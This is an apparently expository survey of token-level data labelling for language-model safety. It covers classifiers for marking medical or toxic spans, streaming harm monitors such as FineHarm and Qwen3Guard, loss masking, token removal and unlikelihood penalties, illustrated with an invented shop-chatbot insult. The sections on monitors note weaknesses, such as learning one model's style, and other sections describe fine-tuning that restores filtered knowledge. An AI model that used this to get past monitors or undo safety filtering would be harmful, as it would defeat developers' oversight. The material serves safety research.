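The classifier had to work with a different tokenizer from Gemma's, and the two don't always split words in the same places. If a marked Gemma token covers only part of a token in the new vocabulary, the whole new token gets the mark, which is similar to the rule in the translation study by Zhang and colleagues. This rule can extend a mark but never shorten it. That is safer for someone who wants to remove all medical text, but it would be riskier for a developer who wants to penalise marked tokens but not their neighbours.

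Their classifier consists of two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. For each token, it joins the two models' activations and applies a linear formula to them.

On held-out web pages, ModernBERT-large reached an F1 of 0.812. It is a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters that also reads in both directions. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each reached 0.880, and the final version, with 224 million, reached 0.894. The final version was less accurate on technical text, scoring 0.856 on a validation set with the same mixture as the training sample, mostly academic papers.

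The 0.894 scored by Rathi and Radford's classifier can't be compared directly with the toxicity tagger's 0.658. The tagger was scored against marks made by people, but the classifier was scored against the autoencoder's labels, so its score measures how well it imitates another program. Some of its apparent errors may be corrections of those labels. Rathi and Radford hoped for this, and write that a good classifier should not agree perfectly with labels this noisy.

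They also trained a classifier for whole documents, which had a test F1 of 0.941 measured against Claude Sonnet 4's label for each document. This score doesn't show that document labels are more accurate than token labels, because the reference is different and it is easier to decide whether a page is about medicine than whether "the" belongs to a medical phrase. The document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the autoencoder. Copying a correct "medical" label to every token in them would therefore mislabel about half the tokens. Only 23 per cent of all documents contained no medical tokens, so most documents classified as non-medical still contained some.

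Coarse labels were more useful as training material. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, copied each label to every token inside, and trained token classifiers on the copies. These classifiers were only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, when judged against the autoencoder's labels. This is probably because "the" appears in medical and non-medical documents alike, so its copied labels largely cancel out, while "catheter" nearly always comes with a medical label.

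In another test, small classifiers labelled the training text for larger ones. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the small one that labelled its text, but the larger document classifier became less accurate than its small counterpart. This matters for a developer whose first labels are poor, because even a small rise in the error rate makes filtering noticeably less effective.

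### Reading the whole text or only the part written so far

A classifier that reads in both directions suits filtering because the training text already exists, so the classifier can use the words after a token as well as those before it. It can mark "piece" in the chatbot's sentence, where "crap" follows, and leave it unmarked where "art" follows, as span-membership labels require.

A monitor is a program that reads an answer as a model writes it and can stop the answer partway. When the monitor reaches "piece", it has read the same text in both sentences, so it must give both the same score. If the training labels are "bad" for one and "fine" for the other, it can at best learn how often each label occurs.

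The invented numbers for the shop's chatbot show what this leads to. After "This phone is a", it writes "piece" with probability 0.10, and "piece of" then becomes the insult with probability 0.6. Suppose a monitor learns from unlimited text by this chatbot, with the usual cross-entropy loss, and that nothing else the chatbot writes is bad. Its ideal scores, computed here from those numbers, depend on the kind of label:

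| Labels used for training | After "a" | After "piece" | After "of" | After "crap" | After a polite request for a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level, copied to each token | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Span-membership | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With copied labels, the monitor learns the violation probability. With span-membership labels, it learns the same values inside the phrase but returns to zero afterwards, even though the text still contains the insult. With a threshold of 0.5, either monitor would stop the text at "piece". This would prevent every insult, but it would also cut off phrases such as "piece of art" or "piece of history" in 4 per cent of all texts. With prefix-based labels, the monitor stops only at "crap", but a service can still block the insult by holding back each token until the monitor has checked it.

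Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm waiting could do. A shop can wait until an insult actually appears, but a developer may prefer to stop instructions for making a weapon as soon as they become likely. A monitor trained on the wrong kind of label will behave differently from what its developer intended.

### FineHarm

*From Judgment to Interference* describes such a monitor and FineHarm, its training dataset of 29,000 answers with a label for every token. The researchers began with about 38,000 answers from an existing collection, written by nine language models. To get more harmful ones, they asked a model without safety training to answer further prompts, and three moderation programs voted on whether each new answer was harmful. This gave 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless answers.

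A language model then split each answer into sentences and labelled every sentence as harmful or not. The researchers kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if it had none. A part-of-speech tagger then picked out the content words to mark in the harmful sentences.

The final dataset has 16,245 harmless answers, 45 per cent fewer than at the start. If the consistency check removed all the missing answers, the sentence labeller found something harmful in nearly half of the answers that had been labelled harmless. This may be because the labeller is prompted to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", and a reasonable answer to a worrying question can easily contain a sensitive sentence.

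The researchers tried three other ways of labelling tokens before settling on this one. After looking at the labels by hand, they found none of the three acceptable. They also trained a version of their monitor, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each kind of label. The scores below are averages of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones, in per cent:

| How tokens get their labels | Score of the monitor |
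|---|---|
| Content words of harmful sentences | 97.9 |
| The whole answer's verdict, copied to each token | 95.4 |
| Words that GPT-4o-mini deletes to make the answer harmless | 92.8 |
| Tokens much likelier under an uncensored model than under its safety-trained twin | 89.9 |

The method in the third row comes closest to asking a language model to mark spans, and in this 2025 test the monitor did better when the answer's verdict was copied to every token instead. But the scores only measure how well the monitor classifies whole answers, which it can do even with rather poor token labels, so they don't show how accurate the marks are. Copied labels teach the monitor the violation probability, which is a good basis for predicting the final verdict, so it isn't surprising that they come within 2.5 points of the best method.

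The monitor, built on Qwen2.5 models, has one part that scores each token and another that judges the whole answer. The second part is used only during training, when an extra term in the loss penalizes contradictions between the two. In use, the monitor stops an answer after a set number of tokens have scored above a threshold. Four tokens worked best, and a lower number catches more harmful answers but causes more false alarms.

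The three monitors, which range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored between 95.6 and 97.9 on FineHarm's own test answers and needed only the first 18 per cent of a harmful answer, on average, to detect it. An ordinary classifier with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 when it read the complete answer and 78.6 when it had to judge each prefix. When judging prefixes, it stopped more than a third of the harmless answers. A program that judges every prefix has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in a single answer, and this one had been trained only on complete answers.

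Stopping after 18 per cent is perhaps too early to be a response to what the answer already contains, because the harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly through the answers. In one example, an answer explains that poaching is illegal and damaging, continues with "However", and then gives instructions. The researchers note approvingly that the monitor pays attention to "However", which is a good warning but harmless in itself. They intended the monitor to anticipate harm, but that makes it a predictor of violations rather than a detector of the token where one occurs.

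The monitors scored much lower on other data, between 64 and 71 on two public collections of toxic text. They still mostly outscored two older classifiers, but on one collection the largest monitor found only 43 per cent of the harmful texts. The way FineHarm was built may be part of the reason. By subtraction, 5,726 of the original harmful answers came from the uncensored model, and none of the harmless ones did. A monitor could raise its score on FineHarm by learning to recognise that model's style, which would not help it on other data.

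### Qwen3Guard

For the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, Qwen put more effort into finding where the unwanted text starts, by sampling continuations and judging each prefix separately. But the tokens from that point onwards take their label from the verdict on the whole answer, so if that verdict were wrong, their labels would be wrong too, however well the procedure located the start.

For the version that judges complete texts, several Qwen models voted on each text, with a small set of human labels as a guide. The models' combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled texts. This is much higher than Gemini's 0.19 for spans in translations, but judging a whole text is also much easier because it doesn't require finding where a span starts and ends.

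Part of the remaining disagreement is about policy. Qwen handled it with a third label, "controversial". They split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the proportion of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked a text "controversial" when the pair's labels differed.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether controversial texts count as safe or unsafe. On Aegis, a test set of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model for complete texts scores 91.4 if they count as unsafe and 76.0 if they count as safe. On ToxicChat, another such set, it scores 68.9 if they count as unsafe and 82.8 if they count as safe. The classifier's outputs are the same each time. Annotators who disagree about what is acceptable can therefore move a marker's score by 14 or 15 points.

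The streaming version also predicts the category of harm, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic. The Qwen team reports a "modest" loss of accuracy compared with the version that reads complete texts. At its largest size, that version averaged 83.9 on seven sets of English answers, using whichever treatment of controversial texts scored better on each set.

Such scores measure whether a monitor flags the right answers, not whether it finds where the unsafe text begins. *NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming monitor built without token-level labels and compares it with Qwen3Guard and the FineHarm monitor using the same kind of rule, which counts an answer as flagged if the monitor fires at any point. Under this rule, a monitor that fired on the first word of every unsafe answer and never on a safe one would get a perfect score. A test of the token labels themselves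 has to record where each answer turns bad. The benchmark by Kavumba and colleagues does this, but only to the nearest sentence.

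## What does a model learn when marked text is left out of training?

The simplest way to handle marked text is to leave it out of training. Suppose a training text reads "This phone is a piece of crap and I want a refund". Document filtering discards the whole text, including the polite request at the end. Loss masking keeps the text but skips the loss at "piece of crap". The model still reads the insult and learns to predict "and I want a refund" after it, but it isn't trained to write the insult. Token removal replaces each marked token with a placeholder and skips the loss there too, so the model reads "This phone is a", three placeholders and the request for a refund.

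A developer could also delete the three words and close the gap. The text would then read "This phone is a and I want a refund", and the model would learn to write such sentences. Wang and colleagues report that the makers of Dolma, an open collection of training text, remove some marked spans outright. Wang and colleagues object that such filtering can damage documents.

### Filtering whole documents

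An early form of document filtering used a list of bad words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of C4, a collection of web pages from 2020, dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Developers then trained several well-known models on C4, including Google's T5.

A word list ignores context, so filtering with one removes pages that discuss a slur along with pages that use it. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues often found the word "bitch", and it always referred to a dog or another animal. They also cite research showing that filters for blocking pornographic websites removed text by or about gay people and text in African American English.

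Filtering at the start of training also gives little protection if later training data contain the filtered words. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi fine-tuned T5 on online comments, about a tenth of which contained a word from the same list. The resulting model is the one whose replies contained toxic spans 8.2 per cent of the time.

They also tested document filtering directly on their summarising model, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 news articles with short summaries. Of the summaries the model wrote, 21.3 per cent contained a name that their program could not find in the article. They removed every training example with such a name in its summary and continued training the model on the rest, but the rate fell only to 13.6 per cent.

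Most of the other output also changed. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and the new summaries scored 48 against the old ones. Only 6.7 per cent were identical. Training a new model from scratch on the filtered examples lowered the rate further, to 9.4 per cent, but made the summaries even less like the old ones (BLEU 36). With PaLM 2, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning on filtered data changed the summaries less (BLEU 72) but lowered the rate only from 25.4 to 22.9 per cent.

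One of their examples is an article about election fraud, in which someone brought 500 postal votes to a polling station. The original summary mentioned "the UK", which the article does not name. The fine-tuned model left out the UK but wrote that "a voter may have contacted the polling station with a ballot paper". The article doesn't report this, but the program would not flag the error because it checks only names.

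Filtering probably didn't cause all of the change in wording. The filtered examples came from the original dataset, not from the model's own summaries, so the model also had more training on wording that wasn't its own. A cleaner test would have compared it with a model trained further on the unfiltered dataset.

### The insult as training data

A small calculation can separate the effect of leaving text out from the effect of training on somebody else's text. If the shop's chatbot writes 2,000 sentences that begin "This phone is", then with the invented numbers used so far, 1,000 of them continue with "a". Of those 1,000, 900 go on with a word other than "piece" and 100 with "piece of". Of those 100, 60 end in "crap", 30 in "art" and 10 in "history". The results below are arithmetic on these counts, not published findings.

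Ordinary training has its lowest loss when the model gives each next token the same share that it has among the training targets at that position. Leaving out text changes those shares. Suppose the shop masks all of "piece of crap" in the 60 insults:

- After "This phone is a", 60 of the 1,000 targets drop out. "Piece" is the target in 40 of the remaining 940, so its probability becomes 0.043.
- After "piece", "of" is the only target, so its probability stays at 1.
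- After "piece of", 30 of the 40 remaining targets are "art" and 10 are "history", which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

These probabilities are the same as in the exact correction, which is, of the models that never write the insult, the one closest to the old model. They match because 60 per cent of the sentences with "piece" end in the insult, so the mask removes 60 per cent of the targets that are "piece". The violation probability is already in the marks, as the share of occurrences of "piece" that a reviewer has marked, so nobody has to compute it.

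If the shop masks only "crap", nothing changes after "This phone is a", and "piece" stays at 0.10. The result is the same as setting the probability of "crap" to zero. The table also includes the option of deleting the whole sentence:

| What the shop leaves out | "a" after "This phone is" | "piece" after "a" | "art" after "piece of" | "crap" after "piece of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
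| only "crap" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "piece of crap" | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.75 | 0 |
| the whole sentence | 0.485 | 0.043 | 0.75 | 0 |

Span-membership labels are therefore the right ones for masking, although the prefix rule is better for deciding which token to forbid. Prefix-based labels would mask "crap" and everything after it, so the shop would lose the polite request for a refund as training text, and its chatbot would still start on "piece" too often.

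Deleting the whole sentence matches the exact correction even at "a", where masking changes nothing. But in this example the sentence is the whole document. Suppose the shop instead trains on 1,000 customer reviews, including 100 complaints, 60 of which contain the insult. Deleting those 60 leaves 40 complaints among 940 reviews, so complaints fall from 10 to 4.3 per cent of the total. The exact correction would reduce their share by the same amount, because it treats a complaint as a step towards the insult, as it does "piece". A shop that objects to the insult but not to complaints would do better to mask the span, which keeps complaints at 10 per cent.

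The calculation assumes unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. It also assumes that the old chatbot wrote the sentences, that the reviewer found every insult and that no other insult can follow. In real training data, most long prefixes appear only once, so the model has to learn how often "piece" is a target from similar prefixes. If the texts come from other writers, the model learns their habits too.

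Masking also doesn't directly make the insult less likely, because the training program doesn't adjust the prediction at a masked "crap". The word becomes less likely only because other sentences have "art" or "history" in the same place. If the shop masked only "crap" and had no such sentences, training would do little to make a chatbot unlearn the insult if it had already learned it.

### Keeping medical knowledge out of a model

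Rathi and Radford's experiments, published in January 2026, concern knowledge rather than phrases. The researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of a model. Their models were too small to show such abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared document filtering, loss masking and token removal with no filtering.

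To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, they varied how strict each filter was, so that it removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all training tokens. For each setting, they trained a model with 521 million parameters and measured its loss on medical and biological articles. A high medical loss means the model predicts medical text badly, which is the aim here. At equal medical loss, which they treat as equal recall, the models with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those with document filtering. This makes sense because only about half the tokens in the documents rejected by their document filter were medical.

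The effect is expressed as a compute slowdown, which compares the computation used to train a filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

These factors can be roughly converted into model sizes. The larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. On that basis, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The paper's stated range starts at 61 million parameters, well above 22 million, so the factor of 7,000 probably depends on how one draws the lower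 end of the curve.

Rathi and Radford point out that loss also makes masking look more effective than it is, because a masked model was never trained to predict medical words. They therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice medical exams. On two of the three exams, filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

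The models also answered health questions in their own words, and a language model graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times according to the figure caption. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with token removal described botulism as a kind of cell division. Document filtering had a milder effect.

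Filtering has to start early. When they began masking only after 40 per cent of the training, it was about ten times less effective.

### Can a model refuse questions about what it never learned?

A developer may still want the model to respond sensibly to questions about the subject left out of training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

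The good result for token removal is surprising because earlier research found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxic text. Rathi and Radford suggest that the tasks differ because a model only has to detect words it has hardly been trained on to refuse a medical question. Toxic language mostly consists of familiar words in new combinations, so a model can't reliably recognise it by looking for unfamiliar words.

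They tested this explanation with small models of 61 million parameters. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but models with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it different rules for different branches of medicine. This refusal training would help the shop little, since "piece" and "of" are familiar words and even "crap" appears in harmless sentences.

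### Later tests and criticism

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison on the same collection with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. At the largest size, the medical loss was 3.04 higher than an unfiltered model's after token removal and 1.27 higher after document filtering. But token removal also did more damage to biology, where it raised the loss by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering.

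The ratio of the medical increase to the biological increase roughly measures how selective each method is. At the largest size, it is 3.0 for token removal and 2.9 for document filtering, and the two methods are about as close at the other three sizes. So in these runs, token removal seems to filter more strongly than document filtering, but not more precisely.

This doesn't refute the original result, because Glarou and Jaggi did not set the filters to reach equal medical loss. Their document filter removed 20 per cent of the tokens, while their token filter removed 15 per cent, or 20 per cent at the largest model size. Medical loss also may not rise in proportion to a filter's strictness. The evidence for the advantage at equal recall therefore still comes from the original experiment with 521-million-parameter models.

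Both studies also measured how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on medical articles, which matters for models that anyone can download and change. In the original experiments at 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took nearly nine times as much text as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage for token removal, only 1.3 times at their smallest model size and 2.2 times at their largest. Their own method, which also trains the model against some of the removed documents, took about 20 times as long to undo as document filtering at the largest size.

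The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test of document filtering on a model's behaviour instead of its medical knowledge. The experimenters used several methods to estimate which of 25,000 fine-tuning documents most influenced a given behaviour, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this did not work significantly better than removing documents at random. One possible reason is that many documents each contribute a little to a general habit, while medical facts come mostly from medical text. Another is that the estimates of influence were poor. The result suggests that developers may struggle to change a model's manner this way, but it doesn't contradict the medical experiments, which chose text by its content.

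*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions that the medical experiments also leave open. One is whether filtering can remove an unwanted ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. The other is whether a model could infer dangerous information from harmless text that passes the filter. Rathi and Radford worry that much larger models might learn the filtered subject from the few examples a filter misses.

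### Wrong labels and the choice of threshold

The effect of such misses depends partly on the length of the mask. Suppose the shop's reviewer misses 6 of the 60 insults. If the shop masks the full span in the other 54, 946 targets remain after "This phone is a", and the new model writes the insult in 6 of 946 cases, or 0.6 per cent. If the shop masks only "crap", the probability of "piece" stays at 0.10. "Crap" is then the target in 6 of the 46 remaining cases after "piece of", so the insult appears in 1.3 per cent of the new model's sentences. The longer mask leads to about half as many insults because the model starts the phrase less often.

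In the medical experiments, the best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Rathi and Radford made it worse on purpose by flipping a random share r of its labels. If a is the classifier's original accuracy, the new error rate is

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The second term stands for correct labels that were not flipped, and the third for wrong labels that a flip corrected. When a is 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. In models with up to 521 million parameters, trained on text filtered with these labels, the first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had less and less effect. The last improvements to an already good classifier therefore help most.

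A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold, so that it marks tokens as medical even at low confidence. The filter then catches nearly all the medical text but also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking on models of the same sizes. The stricter filters gave a better trade-off between medical and other knowledge as the models grew, although they made every model somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford attribute this to a large model being able to learn biology from whatever biology text is left, but not medicine when almost no medical text is left. This only works for a developer with plenty of computing power and enough harmless text to lose much of it.

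Some of the token classifiers used for filtering had learned from labels for whole sentences or documents. Models trained on the filtered text were only slightly worse than when the classifiers had learned from token-level labels, though the gap widened with model size.

### Training a model to read what it shouldn't write

A shop's chatbot may need to understand insults without using them. When an angry customer writes "this piece of crap", for example, the chatbot has to understand that they mean the phone. Wang and colleagues designed Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG) for this purpose in 2025. The method keeps risky tokens in the text as context. One variant masks the loss on those tokens, and the other applies the unlikelihood loss to them.

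They tested both on OLMo 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose makers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They repeated the last stage of its training, about 4 billion tokens, and mixed in 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit discussions. A classifier labelled each Reddit sentence as harmless, possibly toxic or definitely toxic. The masking variant skipped the loss on both toxic groups. The unlikelihood variant penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well had slightly damaged the model.

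They then measured how toxic the models' own text was and how well a simple classifier could recognise toxic comments from the models' internal activations. The model trained in the ordinary way on all the Reddit text wrote by far the most toxic text. Models trained with either variant of SLUNG wrote less, and their activations were better for recognising toxicity. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the models seem to have learned it from the toxic text. The pattern held after further training to follow instructions.

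The unlikelihood penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, was 17.9 with the penalty and 17.1 with masking. The model that had read only harmless Reddit sentences scored about the same as the masked model. On other text there was no difference. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, masking also made better use of the larger amounts.

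A second experiment used invented authors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on statements about them and treated every name as a risky token. The model was supposed to learn the facts without writing the names. They then asked it questions, and the table gives the percentage of answers of each kind:

| Training | Contains a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
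| none | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| ordinary, on everything | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| names penalised | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. Masking nearly stopped this without any penalty. The models wrote "she is best known for" instead, or left out the subject. The calculation with the insult suggests that when the names are removed from the targets, their probability goes to the words that other sentences have in the same place, such as "she".

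The model did lose some knowledge with masking, since the share of fully correct answers fell from 28.2 to 20.8 per cent. The experiments were also limited to one small model. The researchers did not train it from scratch in either test, and they leave that to future work.

### What a model learns from text it only reads

The same experiment supports an objection to masking. The model was not trained to predict the names, but it still learned which facts belong to which author because it read the names as context. Masking is therefore not enough for a developer who wants a model not to know about certain people, though it can satisfy one who only wants the model not to write their names.

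For this reason, Rathi and Radford tried token removal as well as masking. Token removal replaces marked tokens with placeholders, which gives the model less to learn from but leaves gaps in the text. In their largest models, undoing token removal took about four times as much fine-tuning on medical text as undoing masking. The models trained with masking had therefore probably learned something useful from the masked medical words, even though their answers about botulism and other illnesses were just as bad as those of the models trained with token removal.

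*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses the same effect by adding a special marker token to unsafe training text and always masking the loss on the marker. The model learns to behave differently when it reads the marker but isn't trained to write it. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, a model trained with this mask behaved more safely in normal use than one trained without it. The researchers don't know why the mask makes such a difference.

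In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured separately what a model learns from predicting a token and what it learns from reading it. They replaced about a tenth of the words in a training collection with wrong ones and trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 design with roughly 770 million parameters, on 9 billion tokens. The wrong words appeared only as targets in some runs and only as context in others. Random words did more damage as targets, while plausible words, which another language model had chosen to fit the preceding text, did more damage as context. The result also held for newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

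Masking the loss on plausible wrong words did not reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew exactly where the words were. Marking those words as unreliable in the input undid about 40 per cent of the damage. Masking the loss leaves the wrong words in the input, so it can't help if the harm comes from the model using them to predict later words.

It isn't clear how far this applies to unwanted text that someone really wrote. Yuan and colleagues found that a plausible word does harm as context when it doesn't fit what comes next. A customer's "piece of crap" fits the request for a refund that follows, so reading it should help the model predict the request. A false statement may be more like the wrong words in their study. If a product page gives the wrong battery size and then correct advice on charging, the model still learns the advice from a misleading context when the wrong number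 is masked. A placeholder would at least hide the number, but Yuan and colleagues did not test one.

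## What does a model learn when every marked token is penalised?

Leaving "piece of crap" out of the loss only helps if other sentences show what to write in its place. If the chatbot already writes the insult, the shop may want to penalise each marked word instead. This lowers the probability of "crap" even if no training text has "art" in that position. But it also lowers the probability of "piece" and "of", which the prefix rule would leave unmarked because acceptable phrases start with them too.

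### Two ways to penalise a token

The ordinary training loss for a token with probability p is −log p. Negative likelihood reverses the sign, so the loss is log p and falls as the token becomes less probable. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). The two penalties differ most when the token is already improbable. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so training can always lower the loss by making the token less probable. The unlikelihood loss has a minimum of zero and is already close to it when p is 0.001.

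To see how each penalty changes the other words, one has to look at a single training step. A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If training could move the scores at one position freely, a small step would change them in proportion to these amounts:

| Penalty | Score of the marked token | Score of another token with probability p_j |
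|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood | −(1 − p) | + p_j |
| Unlikelihood | −p | + p_j × p / (1 − p) |

With the invented numbers used so far, the chatbot follows "piece of" with "crap" (probability 0.6), "art" (0.3) or "history" (0.1). Unlikelihood pushes "crap" down by 0.6, "art" up by 0.45 and "history" up by 0.15. Negative likelihood pushes "crap" down by 0.4, "art" up by 0.3 and "history" up by 0.1. Negative likelihood pushes hardest against words that the model has almost stopped writing. Once the probability of "crap" has fallen to 0.01, negative likelihood pushes it down by 0.99, while unlikelihood pushes it down by only 0.01.

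*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the unlikelihood formulas and describes the push on the other tokens as a source of instability. The factor p / (1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. But the other tokens' probabilities add up to only 1 − p, so the upward pushes total p, which is never more than 1.

### From repetition to offensive phrases

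Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019 to stop language models repeating themselves. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue texts by always choosing the most probable word. In these continuations, 44 per cent of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text. To reduce this, they first penalised, at every position, the words that had already appeared in the text, while still training the model on the correct next word. The share of repeats fell to 28 per cent. When they also had the model write its own continuations and penalised every token in any repeated sequence, the share fell to 6 per cent. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

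The penalty in the second remedy works like a span-membership label because it covers every token of an unwanted sequence. A program can find repeated sequences on its own, but someone has to specify other kinds of unwanted text. In *Multi-aspect Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) used a list of offensive phrases. Their "block loss" applies unlikelihood to every token of a listed phrase that is two to ten tokens long.

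The researchers tested the block loss on BART, a 2019 model that they had trained to turn bullet points into paragraphs. Half of the test samples contained a listed phrase. The number of outputs with such a phrase fell 29 per cent, from 119 to 84. Some of the remaining phrases may have come from the bullet points, since models for writing assistance tend to repeat offensive content in their input. The researchers reported only this count for the block loss, which doesn't show whether the model also stopped using the phrases' opening words in harmless text.

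### Neither penalty says what to write instead

Both penalties depend only on the probability of the marked token. Once "crap" has a probability of zero after "piece of", the penalty is the same whether the chatbot writes "art" and "history" in their old proportions or always writes "purple". Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi give this as the main fault of both penalties. This fault mattered less in the first remedy for repetition, which also trained the model on the correct next word at the same position. When a chatbot has written an insult itself, there is no correct next word to train on unless a person supplies one.

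The training step favours some replacements over others, which changes their relative probabilities. After a step of size 1 on the scores, unlikelihood would make "art" about four times as probable as "history", up from three times, because it raises the scores of more likely words by more. Training also changes internal numbers that affect the scores at every position, so it can raise the score of a word that fits nowhere.

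Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, make a similar observation about removing facts from a model. The probability of an unwanted token can fall because its own score falls or because other scores rise. They therefore penalise the token's score instead of its probability. If only the score of "crap" fell, "art" and "history" would keep their ratio of three to one, just as they do when a developer sets the probability of "crap" to zero and renormalises. But this loss doesn't hold the other scores in place either, so changes to the shared numbers can still move them.

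In practice, developers combine a penalty with ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi found that without the ordinary training, their small T5 model wrote only disfluent text after a few training steps. Even with it, negative likelihood made the model repeat single words, and one summary ended in a long string of "the". Unlikelihood tended to leave stray question marks. For example, the toxicity tagger marked "troll" in the original model's sentence "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", and the retrained model wrote "I'm sorry, but I'm not a ?? inbot".

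The two losses fail differently, probably because only negative likelihood has no lower limit. It can fall so far that it outweighs any loss on ordinary text, so the model can lower the total loss even while its grammar gets worse. Unlikelihood can't fall that far, but it still doesn't specify which word should replace "troll".

### The insult with all three words penalised

The example of the shop's chatbot shows which words in a phrase a penalty harms most. The results in this part are calculated from invented numbers. Of 1,000 sentences that begin "This phone is a", 900 continue with a word other than "piece", 60 with "piece of crap", 30 with "piece of art" and 10 with "piece of history". The shop applies the unlikelihood loss to all three words of "piece of crap" and the ordinary loss to everything else.

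Let p be the probability of "piece" after "This phone is a". The part of the loss that depends on p is

loss = −60 log(1 − p) − 40 log p − 900 log(1 − p)

The first term comes from the insults and the second from the acceptable phrases. The third comes from the sentences with another word, since those words share the remaining probability, 1 − p. The loss is lowest when 40/p = 960/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.04, close to the exact correction's 0.043.

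After "piece", the next word is always "of", so there is no third term. If q is the probability of "of", the loss is

loss = −60 log(1 − q) − 40 log q

and it is lowest at q = 0.4. So "of" falls from 1 to 0.4, although the exact correction leaves it at 1.

A developer can also multiply the penalty by a weight w. If a word occurs A times in acceptable text and M times in marked text, and other words take its place O times, its best probability is

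A / (A + O + w × M)

With a weight of 10, "piece" falls to 40/1,540, or 0.026, and "of" falls to 40/640, or 0.06. The table also includes the case where no acceptable phrase in the training set begins with "piece".

| Next word | Old model | Exact correction | Penalty, weight 1 | Penalty, weight 10 | Weight 1, no acceptable "piece of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "piece" after "a" | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0 |
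| "of" after "piece" | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| "crap" after "piece of" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "art" after "piece of" | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | not determined |

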